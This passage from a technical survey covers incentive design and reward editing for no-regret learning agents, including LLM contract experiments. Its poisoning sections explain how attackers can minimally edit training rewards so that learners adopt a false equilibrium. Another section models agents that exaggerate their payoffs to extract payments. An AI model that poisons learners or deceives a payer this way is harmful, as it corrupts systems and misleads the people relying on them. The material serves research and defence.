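Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by having the payer play a zero-sum game against the agent, where the agent tries to maximise its payoff plus the payment and the payer tries to minimise the same total. The payments must keep the same average across the agent's actions, so the payer can lower one payment only by raising another. The payer's best strategy is to pay more for the actions the agent likes less until all the actions are equally attractive, at which point the payments reveal the agent's payoffs.

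Let $u$ be the agent's payoffs for its $m$ actions, scaled to a range of 1 and shifted so that they average zero. Payments lie between 0 and 2 and average 1, so the payer's best choice is $p=1-u$. To get there, it starts by paying 1 for every action and adjusts the payments after each round:

$$p^{t+1}=\Pi\bigl[p^t-\eta x^t\bigr].$$

Here $x^t$ is the agent's probability of choosing each action, $\eta$ is a small step size, and $\Pi$ replaces the result with the nearest permitted payments. In effect, the payer offers slightly less for whatever the agent just chose and slightly more for everything else, without needing to know $u$. The average payments reveal $u$ for the following reasons.

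1. If the payer had used $p=1-u$ throughout, the agent would have received exactly 1 per round. The adjustment rule is itself a no-regret algorithm, so the agent's average total can't be much above 1.
2. The agent has little regret, so no single action would have earned much more than 1 per round at the average payments $\bar p$.
3. The entries of $u+\bar p$ average exactly 1. Since none is much above 1, none can be far below it either, and $u$ must be close to $1-\bar p$.

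An agent can't build up a large negative regret here, because the payer's adjustments stop it from earning much more than 1 per round.

In the stag hunt, for example, an agent whose partner plays Hare gets 0 from Stag and 3 from Hare. The payments settle at 5.5 for Stag and 2.5 for Hare, a difference of 3, which is the compensation a lone Stag player needs. If the agent's regret after $T$ rounds is at most $C\sqrt T$, learning its payoffs to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $(m^3+C^2m^2)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds.

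### Separating several agents

An agent's payoffs usually depend on what the others do, so the payer has to keep the others' actions fixed while it studies one agent. It sends each of the others a signal naming an action and pays them 2 each for obeying, which is more than any agent could gain by disobeying. It gives the agent under study a neutral signal and the adjustable payments. The payer repeats this for every agent and every combination of the others' actions.

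The signals also deal with the agents' memory. Zhang and colleagues assume that each agent has low regret for each signal separately, so an agent's gains from following instructions can't offset its regret while the payer is studying the agent's payoffs.

The number of rounds is polynomial in $M$, the number of possible outcomes, and grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. With $n$ agents, any method needs at least about $nM\log(1/\varepsilon)/\log M$ rounds, because there are roughly $nM$ payoff differences to learn and each round reveals only one outcome. Any method also needs at least $C^2/4\varepsilon^2$ rounds, because with fewer rounds, an agent could act as if its payoffs were slightly different and still satisfy the regret limit.

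A game with ten agents and five actions each has about 78 million payoff differences. A payer that has chosen a single target outcome needs only 40, four for each agent, and could learn them in ten stages instead of 19.5 million. But a payer that wants the best outcome doesn't know in advance which differences matter, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether it can steer well without learning the whole game.

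### What the lessons cost

The payer pays throughout the learning period, so its total payment is at most proportional to the number of agents times the number of rounds. In some games it can't pay much less. For example, suppose one agent can gain 1 by switching the game off, which leaves all the others with a payoff of zero. The payer then learns about the others only in rounds when it pays this agent at least 1 to leave the game on.

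Learning the agents' payoffs can still cost less than overpaying them. In the prisoner's dilemma, each learning round costs about 15, with 5 going to the agent under study and 10 to the other. Offering each agent the full range of 5 would cost 10 per round. Learning therefore costs 5 more per round, but once the payer knows the payoffs, it saves 6 per round compared with that offer. It recovers the extra expense in fewer rounds than it spent learning, although it can't rely on the agents to cooperate while it learns.

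Trial offers do work if every test starts afresh. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026), the agents get a new signal, called a context, for each test. The paper assumes that an agent learns separately in each context. The payer tests two offers at a time, one on each side of the midpoint of the remaining range, so that at least one is far enough from the true value to give a clear result.

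The agent whose partner always plays Hare has a payoff range of 4. Suppose its regret over $N$ rounds is at most $4\sqrt N$. The payer first tests offers of 1 and 3 for playing Stag, for 256 rounds each. At an offer of 1, the agent gets 2 less from Stag than from Hare, and its regret can't exceed 64, so it plays Stag at most 32 times. The payer concludes that the agent needs an offer of at least 0.67 to play Stag. At an offer of 3 the agent is indifferent, so that test may be inconclusive. If it is, the two tests shrink the possible range by a sixth, from 0–4 to 0.67–4, which is the least that a pair of tests can achieve.

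Later tests need more rounds because the offers are closer together, and the last few account for most of the total. For several agents, the number of rounds is on the order of $Mn^3C^2/\varepsilon^2$, which grows much more slowly with $M$ than Zhang and colleagues' bound. The weak point is the assumption that agents start fresh with each new signal, since an agent that recognises the same game may well use what it learned before.

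### Paying for as long as it is worthwhile

A payer that doesn't know the game can't choose a target in advance. Zhang and colleagues therefore give it a utility $U_0$ for each outcome and let it maximise this utility minus its payments. Their solution concept is the correlated equilibrium with payments. The payer draws a combination of actions $a$ from a distribution $\mu$, privately recommends to each agent its part, and promises payments $P_i$ that can depend on everyone's recommendations and actions. The pair $(\mu,P)$ is an equilibrium if no agent can gain on average by disobeying any of its recommendations. Its value to the payer is

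$$F(\mu,P)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\mu}\Bigl[U_0(a)-\sum_i P_i(a,a)\Bigr],$$

where $P_i(a,a)$ is the payment to agent $i$ when everyone obeys. If these payments are all zero, the definition reduces to an ordinary correlated equilibrium. When the payoffs are known, a linear program finds the best equilibrium with payments in time polynomial in $M$.

A payer can sometimes do best by paying only one agent to cooperate. Suppose the payer in the prisoner's dilemma wants to maximise the agents' total payoff from the game, minus what it spends. Mutual defection is worth 2 to the payer. Mutual cooperation is also worth 2, because it gives the agents 6 but costs the payer 4. The payer does better by tossing a coin to decide which agent cooperates and paying that agent 1. The agents then get 5 from the game, so the outcome is worth 4 to the payer. With the payment included, each agent averages 3, as much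 as it would get from unpaid mutual cooperation.

*A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025) proves that in some games, the payer can't steer no-regret learners to its target if its average payment falls to zero over time, even if it also gives them information.

The best correlated equilibrium with payments has value $F^*$. Against some no-regret learners, even a payer that knows the game can get only about $F^*$ in the long run. A payer that doesn't know the agents' goals at the start can get within an amount proportional to $T^{-1/4}$ of $F^*$ over $T$ rounds. It studies each agent for $T^{2/3}$ rounds in each situation, computes the best equilibrium for its estimates, and then steers the agents there, adding a bonus to cover its estimation errors. The losses from learning shrink as $T^{-1/3}$, faster than the $T^{-1/4}$ losses from steering,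 so having to learn the agents' goals doesn't slow the overall rate.

The constant multiplying $T^{2/3}$ can still be enormous. Over a million rounds, each learning stage lasts $T^{2/3}$ = 10,000 rounds. Two agents with two actions each need four stages, which take up 4% of the rounds. Ten agents with five actions each would need about 195 billion rounds of learning.

Yorulmaz and Başar extend the approach to games with several moves in which the payer sees only the agents' moves. They compare the payer's results with the best equilibrium it could reach without payments, so its average payment can fall to zero, at a rate of about $T^{-1/8}$. The shortfall from that equilibrium shrinks at about $T^{-1/4}$. But the payer has to learn the value of each action for every combination of complete plans, which can mean up to 98,304 values even in two-player Kuhn poker, a three-card game.

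In the experiments, agents in a stag hunt began to follow recommendations almost at once, but the recommendations took longer to improve. In Kuhn poker, average payments and both measures of error fell over 50,000 rounds. These averages cover only the steering rounds, so they leave out what the payer spent on learning.

### Very large populations

A large population has too many agents to study one by one, so a mean-field game treats them as interchangeable and lets each one's reward depend on the others only through the overall distribution of behaviour. In *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty*, the payer knows neither the agents' own rewards nor how their actions change their situation. After each round, it sees the distribution and the record of one randomly chosen agent, including noisy observations of its rewards.

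The payer may not know which distributions are possible. A city that wants its taxis spread evenly at noon, for example, may not know whether traffic allows it. The payer therefore aims for a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, since it can always reward agents for following a rule. It keeps a list of all the models that fit its observations and chooses the policy that would do best under the most favourable one. Either the policy works as well as hoped, or the results rule out some of the models.

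The payer changes its target only when its number of observations of some action in some situation has doubled, because frequent changes would bring back the problem of agents with negative regret. With 10 time steps, five situations and three actions, this allows at most about 3,000 changes in a million rounds. The agents must also have low regret over every stretch of rounds, not just over the whole period, which is a stronger assumption than before.

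If the agents care only about the payments, the average payment falls to zero. Otherwise the payer may have to pay forever, so its spending is measured against a baseline that makes all actions equally attractive by topping up every agent's reward to the highest possible level. For typical learners, total spending above this baseline grows as about $T^{3/4}$, so the average excess falls to zero.

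The baseline itself can be wasteful. When everyone cooperates in a population playing the prisoner's dilemma, it pays each cooperator 2 per round, the same as the price formula. But if the target in the stag hunt is for everyone to play Hare, it pays each agent 1 per round to keep them at an equilibrium that could be maintained for free. The researchers acknowledge that cheaper baselines may exist.

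### Unknown learning rules

Huang and colleagues study the opposite case, where the payer knows the agents' payoffs but not how they learn. Their agents are Markovian, meaning they respond only to their present state and rewards. The payer has a finite list of possible learning rules that includes the true one. It can simulate every rule, but it gets only one run with the real agents.

The payer's strategy has to depend on history because two sets of agents can behave identically now but respond differently to the next payment. Only their past responses show which rule they follow. The payer therefore trains a strategy that does well on average across the list of possible rules and adapts to how the agents respond. In the stag hunt with two possible learning rates, this uncertainty made the payer spend slightly more on faster learners and steer slower ones less reliably.

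A harder test involved ten agents. Each was either ordinary or one of two avaricious types with different payment thresholds, which gave 59,049 possible combinations. Avaricious agents slow their learning only when the payment exceeds their threshold, so the payer has to make some generous offers to tell the types apart. A strategy trained to do this identified the types almost perfectly within 30 steps, while random offers took more than 300. The trained strategy's overall cost and success were close to those of a payer that knew the types from the start.

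### Agents that exaggerate

An agent that knows the payer is learning can try to influence what the payer learns. *Mitigating Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Contracts with Non-Myopic Agents* (2024) gives the example of a driver who pretends to care more about travel time to get a larger reward for driving economically.

In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose an agent behaves during the learning period as if it gained 4 by defecting against a cooperator, when it really gains 2. The payer raises its offer for cooperating until the agent cooperates half the time. At that offer, cooperating is actually better for the agent by 2, so defecting half the time loses it an average of 1 per round. After the learning period, it collects 4 per round for cooperating instead of 2, so it recovers its loss in half as many rounds as the learning took.

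The no-regret assumption rules out exaggeration on this scale when $T$ is large, because the agent passes up too much money during the learning period. But the assumption doesn't show that such behaviour is irrational, because regret doesn't account for the agent's influence on later payments, which is its reason for exaggerating. Agents that satisfy the assumption can exaggerate only slightly. With regret of at most $\sqrt N$ over $N=10{,}000$ rounds, an agent can safely misstate its payoffs by about 0.5% of their range.

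Huang and colleagues' guarantees hold if the list of learning rules includes the agents' behaviour, however greedy it is. They don't cover an agent that refuses to cooperate while the payer is exploring and cooperates later, because its behaviour depends on more than its current state and the current payments.

In *Learning to Lead*, Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025) study a single agent that, in each round, may deliberately misreport its private information and takes an action the payer can't see. The agent maximises its total reward but values later rewards less. The payer's algorithm includes a delay that makes the agent behave almost as if it cared only about the present round. Over $T$ rounds, the payer's total shortfall, compared with what it could achieve with such a short-sighted agent, then grows only as about $\sqrt T$.

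The more patient the agent, the longer the delay has to be. If an agent discounts rewards by 10% per round, an extra 2 per round forever is worth 20 to it now, but less than 1 if the money starts 29 rounds later. At a discount of 0.1%, the delay has to be about 7,600 rounds to bring the value below 1. If an agent's owner doesn't mind waiting, a delay gives the agent no reason to be honest. The result also covers only one agent, not several that deceive the payer together.

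A payer can remove the incentive to exaggerate by committing to an offer that doesn't depend on what the agents reveal. In the prisoner's dilemma, a fixed offer of 2.5 each costs 5 instead of 4, and it works if neither agent's true gain from defecting against a cooperator exceeds 2.5. The marginal-share rule for dividing a fixed budget also removes this incentive, because it ignores the agents' private costs. When the target is already an equilibrium, a promise based on the full payoff range works without the payer having to learn the agents' goals, but such large promises give colluding agents more to collect.

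## Changing the rewards from which agents learn

A payer that controls what the agents learn from can edit the rewards themselves, either during training or in a stored record of past play. Its cost is then usually measured as the sum of the absolute changes to all the payoffs, instead of money paid. Unlike promised payments, edits can also lower payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payer can make cooperating strictly dominant by cutting a lone defector's payoff from 5 to 2.9 and raising a lone cooperator's from 0 to 1.1. These changes add up to 6.4 for the two agents, the same as with promised payments, but the payer owes nothing when both cooperate.

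A developer who repairs a badly designed game and an attacker who corrupts a good one solve the same optimisation problem with different targets.

### The smallest edit that leaves one equilibrium

Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2024), in *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, study the problem for two agents in a zero-sum game, where one agent's gain is the other's loss. A single matrix $R$ describes such a game, with entry $R_{ij}$ giving what agent 1 wins from agent 2 when agent 1 plays $i$ and agent 2 plays $j$. All equilibria give agent 1 the same expected payoff, called the value of the game.

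The payer starts from a matrix $R^\circ$. It chooses a target $(p,q)$, the probabilities with which each agent should play its actions, and a range for the value. It then solves

$$\min_R\ \sum_{i,j}|R_{ij}-R^\circ_{ij}|\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\begin{cases}(p,q)\text{ is the only Nash equilibrium of }R,\\ \underline v\le \text{value}(R)\le\overline v,\\ -b\le R_{ij}\le b.\end{cases}$$

Let $I$ and $J$ be the sets of actions that agents 1 and 2 use in the target. The target is the only equilibrium and has value $v$ exactly when three conditions hold.

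1. Against $q$, every action in $I$ earns agent 1 exactly $v$, and every other action earns less.
2. Against $p$, every action in $J$ costs agent 2 exactly $v$, and every other action costs more.
3. The matrix $\begin{pmatrix}R_{IJ}&-\mathbf 1\\ \mathbf 1^\top&0\end{pmatrix}$ is invertible, where $R_{IJ}$ is the part of $R$ that covers the actions in $I$ and $J$.

The first two conditions make the target an equilibrium, and the third excludes all others. Suppose $q'$ were agent 2's part in another equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, agents can combine their parts from different equilibria and still be in equilibrium, so $q'$ would be a best response to $p$ and would use only actions in $J$. Every action in $I$ would also earn $v$ against $q'$. Together with the requirement that probabilities sum to 1, this gives linear equations with the matrix in condition 3. If the matrix is invertible, $q$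 is the only solution. The same argument applies to agent 1.

An invertible matrix has to be square, so both agents must use the same number of actions in the target. Wu and colleagues prove that this is the only restriction on the target, as long as the permitted range includes a value strictly between $-b$ and $b$.

If the payer replaces "less" and "more" with a small fixed margin, the first two conditions become linear constraints, and standard software can find the cheapest edit that meets them. The third condition is not linear, so the method leaves it out at first, then adds a tiny random multiple of a generalised rock-paper-scissors game that has the target as its only equilibrium. The result meets all three conditions with probability 1, and its cost can be as close to the minimum as the payer likes. On a laptop, the method handled games with 512 actions per agent in about 10 seconds.

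### A worked example

In a simplified version of the game Morra, each agent shows one or two fingers. Agent 1 wins the total number of fingers if it is even and loses that number if it is odd.

| Agent 1 shows | Agent 2 shows one | Agent 2 shows two |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | −3 |
| Two | −3 | 4 |

In the only equilibrium, both agents show one finger with probability 7/12. Agent 1 then loses 1/12 per game on average. Suppose the payer wants to make the game fair without changing how the agents play. Write the new payoffs as $a$ and $b$ in the first row and $c$ and $d$ in the second. Both rows must earn zero against agent 2's mixture, and both columns must cost zero against agent 1's:

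$$7a+5b=0,\quad 7c+5d=0,\quad 7a+5c=0,\quad 7b+5d=0.$$

So $b=c$, $a=-5b/7$ and $d=-7b/5$, which leaves one number to choose. Keeping $d$ at 4 changes the payoffs least. Then $b$ and $c$ are −2.86, $a$ is 2.04, and the changes total 0.327. The determinant of the matrix in condition 3 is $a-b-c+d$, or about 11.8, so the equilibrium is unique. Adding 1/12 to every payoff would also work, but the changes would total 0.333.

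A payer might instead pay in every round the amount by which it changes the payoff the agents actually receive. Both edits then cost 1/12 per round on average. No edit can cost less, because agent 1's average payoff has to rise by that amount. If the target involves no randomisation, this running cost can be zero, because the payer can often leave the target's payoff alone and change only the payoffs of other outcomes.

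Changing the payoffs can also make a good strategy easier to find. In a five-action version of rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium uses three actions with probability 1/9 each and two with probability 1/3 each. Wu and colleagues make all five equally likely by tripling the stakes between the last two actions, at a total cost of 4.

### Games with changing states

In a Markov game, the agents' actions affect both their immediate payoffs and the state they face next. The payer can edit the payoffs but not the way states change. In period $h$ and state $s$, the agents respond to the immediate payoff plus the expected value of continuing:

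$$Q_h(s,i,j)=R_h(s,i,j)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,i,j)\,v_{h+1}(s').$$

Here $P_h$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$, and $v_{h+1}(s')$ is the value of the game from that state on. The three conditions must now hold for the matrix $Q_h(s)$ in every state and period. The target is then the only Markov perfect equilibrium, meaning the only strategies that form an equilibrium from every state onwards. The constraints are still linear, because the payer can treat the future values as extra unknowns. Editing a late payoff also changes the incentives in every earlier state that can lead to it.

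### When a strict equilibrium is unique

An equilibrium is strict if any agent that deviates alone does worse. In a zero-sum game, a strict equilibrium is the only equilibrium. If there were another, agent 2 could switch to its strategy from that one while agent 1 kept its own, and the result would still be an equilibrium. This is impossible because, under strictness, any such switch would lower agent 2's payoff.

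This fails in other games, such as the stag hunt. Mutual Stag and mutual Hare are both strict equilibria, but one agent playing Stag while the other plays Hare is not an equilibrium. A payer that checks only whether the target is strict could therefore leave the agents in the worse equilibrium.

Han, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Game Changer Problem*, therefore use a strict equilibrium for zero-sum games and strict dominance for all others. They also require every payoff to come from a fixed list, such as win, lose and draw. A zero-sum game needs at least three values on the list, because agent 1 must get less than the target payoff if it deviates and more than the target payoff if agent 2 deviates. Dominance in other games needs only two values, a high payoff for the target action and a low one for every other action.

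When payoffs must come from a fixed list of values, an edit with the exact minimum cost exists, because the margin can't shrink below the gap between two listed values. If any payoff were allowed, the payer could always save a little more by shrinking the margin. For a zero-sum game, the algorithm tries each listed value as the target payoff and moves every other payoff to the nearest listed value that satisfies the inequalities.

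Restricting payoffs to a fixed list can require larger changes. If stag hunt payoffs must be 0, 3 or 4, the payer has to raise a lone Stag player's payoff from 0 to 4. Doing this for both agents costs 8, compared with 6.2 when any payoff is allowed. Making mutual Stag the only equilibrium would again require a change for only one agent, at a cost of 4.

If the game is zero-sum, strictness is also enough to make no-regret learners converge to the equilibrium. Han and colleagues note that this follows because a strict equilibrium in such a game is the only coarse correlated equilibrium too.

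### Editing the training data

Agents that learn from records of past play never see the payoff matrix, so they have to estimate it. In *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2024) ask how much an attacker must change the recorded rewards to make two such agents adopt a false equilibrium in a zero-sum game.

The attacker may not know exactly how the agents learn. It assumes only that they consider a payoff for outcome $a$ plausible if it is within $\rho(a)$ of the recorded average $\hat R(a)$. The radius $\rho(a)$ is typically proportional to $1/\sqrt{N(a)}$, where $N(a)$ is the number of records of that outcome. The attack is certain to work if the target is the only equilibrium of every plausible game.

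The edit must therefore leave room for error. The true target payoff might be $\rho(z)$ worse for an agent than the average suggests, and the payoff from a deviation might be better by its own radius. With a further margin $\iota>0$ to ensure strictness, the smallest edit to the rewards $r_k$ solves

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{\tilde r}\ &\sum_k|\tilde r_k-r_k|\\
\text{subject to}\quad &\hat R(z)-\hat R(i,z_2)\ge \iota+\rho(z)+\rho(i,z_2)\quad\text{for every } i\ne z_1,\\
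&\hat R(z_1,j)-\hat R(z)\ge \iota+\rho(z)+\rho(z_1,j)\quad\text{for every } j\ne z_2,\\
&-b\le\tilde r_k\le b,
\end{aligned}$$

where $\hat R$ averages the edited rewards $\tilde r_k$. Averages are linear in the rewards, so this is a linear program. (The printed definition of a strict equilibrium has the two agents' inequalities the wrong way round, but the paper's sample attack has them right.) The constraints involve only the target and the outcomes one deviation away from it. Records of other outcomes can stay as they are.

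In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the false equilibrium is for both agents to play Rock. If each relevant outcome appears once in the data and the agents trust the averages completely, making Rock the best reply to Rock by a margin of 0.01 requires changing the payoffs by 2.02 in total. The edited data make Paper lose slightly to Rock for both agents. If the agents allow for an error of 0.2 in each payoff, Rock's payoff has to exceed each alternative's by at least 0.41 instead of 0.01, and the total rises to 2.82. With payoffs limited to between −1 and 1, the attack becomes impossible once the allowance exceeds 0.495. Agents that allow for errors that large would also have trouble learning the true equilibrium.

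More data increases the total edit, because the attacker has to move an average over more records. In a penalty-kick game with random rewards, the total edit averaged 1.06 with one record of each outcome and 99.47 with a hundred. An older attack, which made the target dominant instead of just the unique equilibrium, needed about twice as large an edit.

Agents that are uncertain about the payoffs cannot be misled into a false equilibrium in which they randomise. The probabilities in such an equilibrium depend on the exact payoffs, so no single mixture can be the only equilibrium of every plausible game. This limit does not apply to the Morra edit, because its agents know the new payoffs exactly.

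### Changing the game during play

The payer can also change the rewards while the agents learn from repeated play. Ma, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing*, assume the payer knows the original game and can change it before every round. The agents see only their own payoffs and use no-regret algorithms. The payer's cost in each round is the size of its change to the payoffs for the outcome the agents play, so changes to the payoffs for other outcomes cost nothing.

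The payer keeps the payoffs of the target outcome unchanged and adjusts the others so that each agent's action in that outcome is strictly dominant. To do this, the payer must be able to both raise and lower payoffs. With payoffs between 0 and 5, this method can produce the following version of the prisoner's dilemma.

| Own action | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 4 |
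| Defect | 2 | 1 |

1. Defecting now costs an agent at least 1 per round, whatever the other does.
2. If an agent's regret over a million rounds is at most 5,000, it defects at most 5,000 times.
3. At least one agent therefore defects in at most 10,000 rounds, or 1% of the total.
4. The payer pays nothing when both cooperate and 7 when only one does, so its total cost is at most 70,000, or 0.07 per round.

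If regret grows as $T^\alpha$ with $\alpha<1$, both the number of rounds off target and the total cost grow no faster than $T^\alpha$. For learners with regret $\sqrt T$, the total cost therefore grows no faster than $\sqrt T$, whereas the bound for non-negative payments grows as $T^{3/4}$. The payer does not need to pay a bonus at the target because it can instead lower the agents' payoffs for deviating from it.

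A larger edit can cost less in this setting. The smaller edit, which totals 6.4, makes defecting worse by only 0.1, so each agent could defect 50,000 times with the same regret. The limit on the total cost would then be 320,000, more than four times the limit for the larger edit.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on simulated learners that used EXP3.P, a standard no-regret algorithm. Costs are in each game's own units.

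| Game | Target | Rounds on target, 10 thousand → 10 million rounds | Average cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both stay silent | 85% → 99% | 0.71 → 0.03 |
| Volunteer's dilemma, three agents | All volunteer | 60% → 98% | 0.98 → 0.05 |
| Shared pasture, two farmers | 10 sheep each instead of 12 | 41% → 98% | 9.4 → 0.5 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Rock against Paper | 34% → 88% | 1.7 → 0.40 |

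The last target is harder because Rock against Paper already gives one agent the worst possible payoff, so the payer can't make that agent's other actions pay less. The payer has to start with a different game in which the target is dominant, then gradually move every outcome's payoff towards the target's original one. The target action's advantage shrinks slowly enough that its sum over all rounds grows faster than the agents' regret. For learners with regret $\sqrt T$, both the total cost and the number of rounds in which the agents miss the target grow as about $T^{3/4}$.

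These low costs depend on how much the payer can change a single payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator. If a monitor blocked any change larger than 1.5, cutting the defector's payoff wouldn't be enough to offset that gain. The payer would also have to raise each agent's payoff for mutual cooperation by more than 0.5, which would cost more than 1 in every round. If the limit were 1, the payer couldn't make cooperating strictly dominant.

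### Learners that tolerate corrupted rewards

Some learning rules limit the damage that a given amount of corruption can do. *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2024) studies agents that see what each of their actions would have earned in every round. Corruption in a round is measured by the largest change to any of those payoffs, including those for actions the agent didn't choose. If total corruption over $T$ rounds is $C$, the agents' average play approaches an equilibrium of the true game, with an error that grows at most roughly in proportion to $C/T$. To keep them away from every such equilibrium, an attacker must therefore increase total corruption roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

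This is consistent with the low cost of game redesign. The edited prisoner's dilemma lowers the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 2 in every round. If nobody defects, Tsuchiya and colleagues would still count this as a corruption of 3 per agent per round, while Ma and colleagues would count it as zero. Whether the attack is expensive depends on whether the attacker bears a cost for changing payoffs that nobody receives.

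Agents can also cause corruption by departing from their learning rules. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026) finds that the upper bound on an agent's regret grows only with the square root of its opponent's departures, but in direct proportion to the agent's own corruption. No learning rule can avoid this proportional growth.

For agents that learn from stored data, researchers usually limit the share of records that an attacker can change. *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) proves that some error is unavoidable for any learner and gives methods that come close to this minimum. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the work to any number of agents that learn from people's preferences between pairs of recorded episodes. It measures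 error by the Nash gap, the sum of what each agent could gain by deviating alone. For a single outcome of a one-shot game, this sum equals Monderer and Tennenholtz's price.

If an attacker changes a share $\varepsilon$ of the records, the corruption adds a term to the upper bound on the Nash gap. This term is nearly proportional to $\varepsilon$ when the data cover all relevant behaviour well, but proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$ when they cover only an equilibrium and deviations from it by one agent at a time. Reducing the corrupted share from 1% to 0.01% therefore shrinks the term by a factor of nearly 100 in the first case and 10 in the second.

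Coverage matters because an attacker can concentrate on rare outcomes. In the penalty-kick example, the attacker has to rewrite one of four equally common outcomes, or a quarter of the data. If that outcome made up only 1% of the records, changing that 1% would be enough. The two robust methods for finding a Nash equilibrium are computationally intractable, so the researchers offer a faster one that finds a coarse correlated equilibrium, with an error that again grows as $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

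Some environments are hard to attack even if the learner takes no precautions. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a single agent whose rewards depend linearly on known features of its situation and action. The paper tests whether new rewards within the permitted range could make the target behaviour strictly better than every alternative while leaving that behaviour's own rewards unchanged. If so, an attacker can succeed against any no-regret learner at a total cost that grows more slowly than $T$. If not, the cost has to grow in proportion to $T$, even against a standard algorithm with no defences.

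Shared features can make such rewards impossible. Suppose an agent has three actions, and the features of the target action are halfway between those of the other two. The target action's reward is then always the average of the other two rewards, so no consistent set of rewards can make it the best action. In the games that Ma and colleagues edited, the payer could change each outcome's payoff separately, so this problem did not arise.

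Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also applied the test to standard reinforcement-learning tasks, using linear approximations learned from data. The tasks the test classified as robust were much harder to poison, although the theory gives no guarantee for the original, nonlinear tasks.

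## What experiments with AI agents show

Early experiments mostly used small reinforcement-learning agents, whose rewards a researcher can change directly. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, in *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2020), trained a planner to give extra rewards and punishments by predicting how these would alter the agents' next learning step. Agents that would otherwise have learned to defect in simple games learned to cooperate. In some games, cooperation lasted after the researchers switched the planner off, while other games needed continued incentives, although the amounts shrank over time.

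In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), Yang, Li and colleagues removed the central planner and had each agent learn to reward the others based on how those rewards would change what the others learned. In *Get It in Writing* (2023), Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell let agents agree on binding transfers before they played. Tewolde and colleagues note that some contracts of this kind can rule out every wasteful equilibrium but may divide the gains very unequally.

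### Rewards that no one pays

*Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) applies the idea to electricity use. Two households want to run an appliance at the same time of day. If both do, high demand raises the price and each pays $500. If one waits for the second half of the day, each pays $250 for electricity, but the delay is as bad for the household that waits as losing another $300. The total cost falls from $1,000 to $800, yet the household that waits could save $50 by switching back. By the price formula, an outside payer could secure this schedule for $50 and save the households $200.

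Perera and colleagues instead add a non-monetary bonus to the reward from which each household's agent learns. The agent gets the bonus if it has accepted a higher cost to help others, and both its own cost and the population's are below average. They tested it in a simplified repeated game in which the households can take turns waiting. In 1,000 simulations with a 51% chance of another round, populations without the bonus mostly ended up with both households using their preferred time. With the bonus, the households took turns, which cut costs by about 25%. Turn-taking was already an equilibrium, so the bonus only had to help the agents find it.

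The bonus also produced turn-taking when another round was much less likely, but turn-taking may not benefit both owners in that case. In the same game with a 30% chance of another round, the household that waits first has an expected cost about 15% higher than if both had always used their preferred time. A payment would compensate that household, whereas an internal bonus only makes its agent willing to accept the loss. When only one of two populations used the bonus, both had lower costs than when neither used it, but the population without the bonus benefited more if the game was likely to end soon.

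A reward also has to reach every agent whose help is needed. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026), a language model designed rewards for pairs of learning agents. In one task, one chef depended on another for supplies. When both chefs got credit for an intermediate step, the teams scored about 66 with a manually designed reward and 68 with the language model's. When only the chef who carried out the step got credit, both scores fell to 0.4.

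### Contracts between language models

Tewolde and colleagues tested six language models in four social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-agent public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one agent decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the proceeds. In the traveller's dilemma, two agents each name a price, and the agent with the lower price earns a bonus. One can calculate from the published payoffs how much an outside payer would have to spend to get full cooperation.

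| Game | Joint gain over everyone defecting | Price of full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 2 |
| Public goods | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 6 | 2 |
| Trust game | 12 | 10 |

The experiment had no outside payer. In the contract condition, each model proposed payments between the agents and the models voted on the proposals. The winning proposal took effect only if the agents accepted it. In the mediation condition, the models proposed and voted on a mediator that would act for any agent that delegated its choice. The next table gives the average share of the possible gain that the models achieved. The last column shows the results of a simulation where users kept switching to the models that earned more.

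| Condition | All six models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, new partners each round | 23–32% | – |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

The contracts worked largely because they made cooperation an easy choice. The models' proposals would have made cooperation at least weakly dominant 94% of the time in the public goods game and 81% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. Most models then cooperated. GPT-4o was less reliable, and sometimes recognised that an action was dominant but still chose at random in order to "stay unpredictable". A payer that relies on dominance therefore has to allow for agents that understand the offer but don't act on it.

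The contracts cost no outside money, but they benefited some models more than others. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114% of the gain it would have had if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56%. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

The stag hunt offers some evidence on promised payments that never have to be made, since a contract there only has to protect a player who chooses Stag alone and no payment is due if everyone chooses it. Contracts solved the coordination problem for GPT-5.2, which often missed the better equilibrium without help, but not for GPT-4o or Qwen3-30B. However, the models could count on the game to enforce the contract, so the result doesn't show whether they would trust an outside payer.

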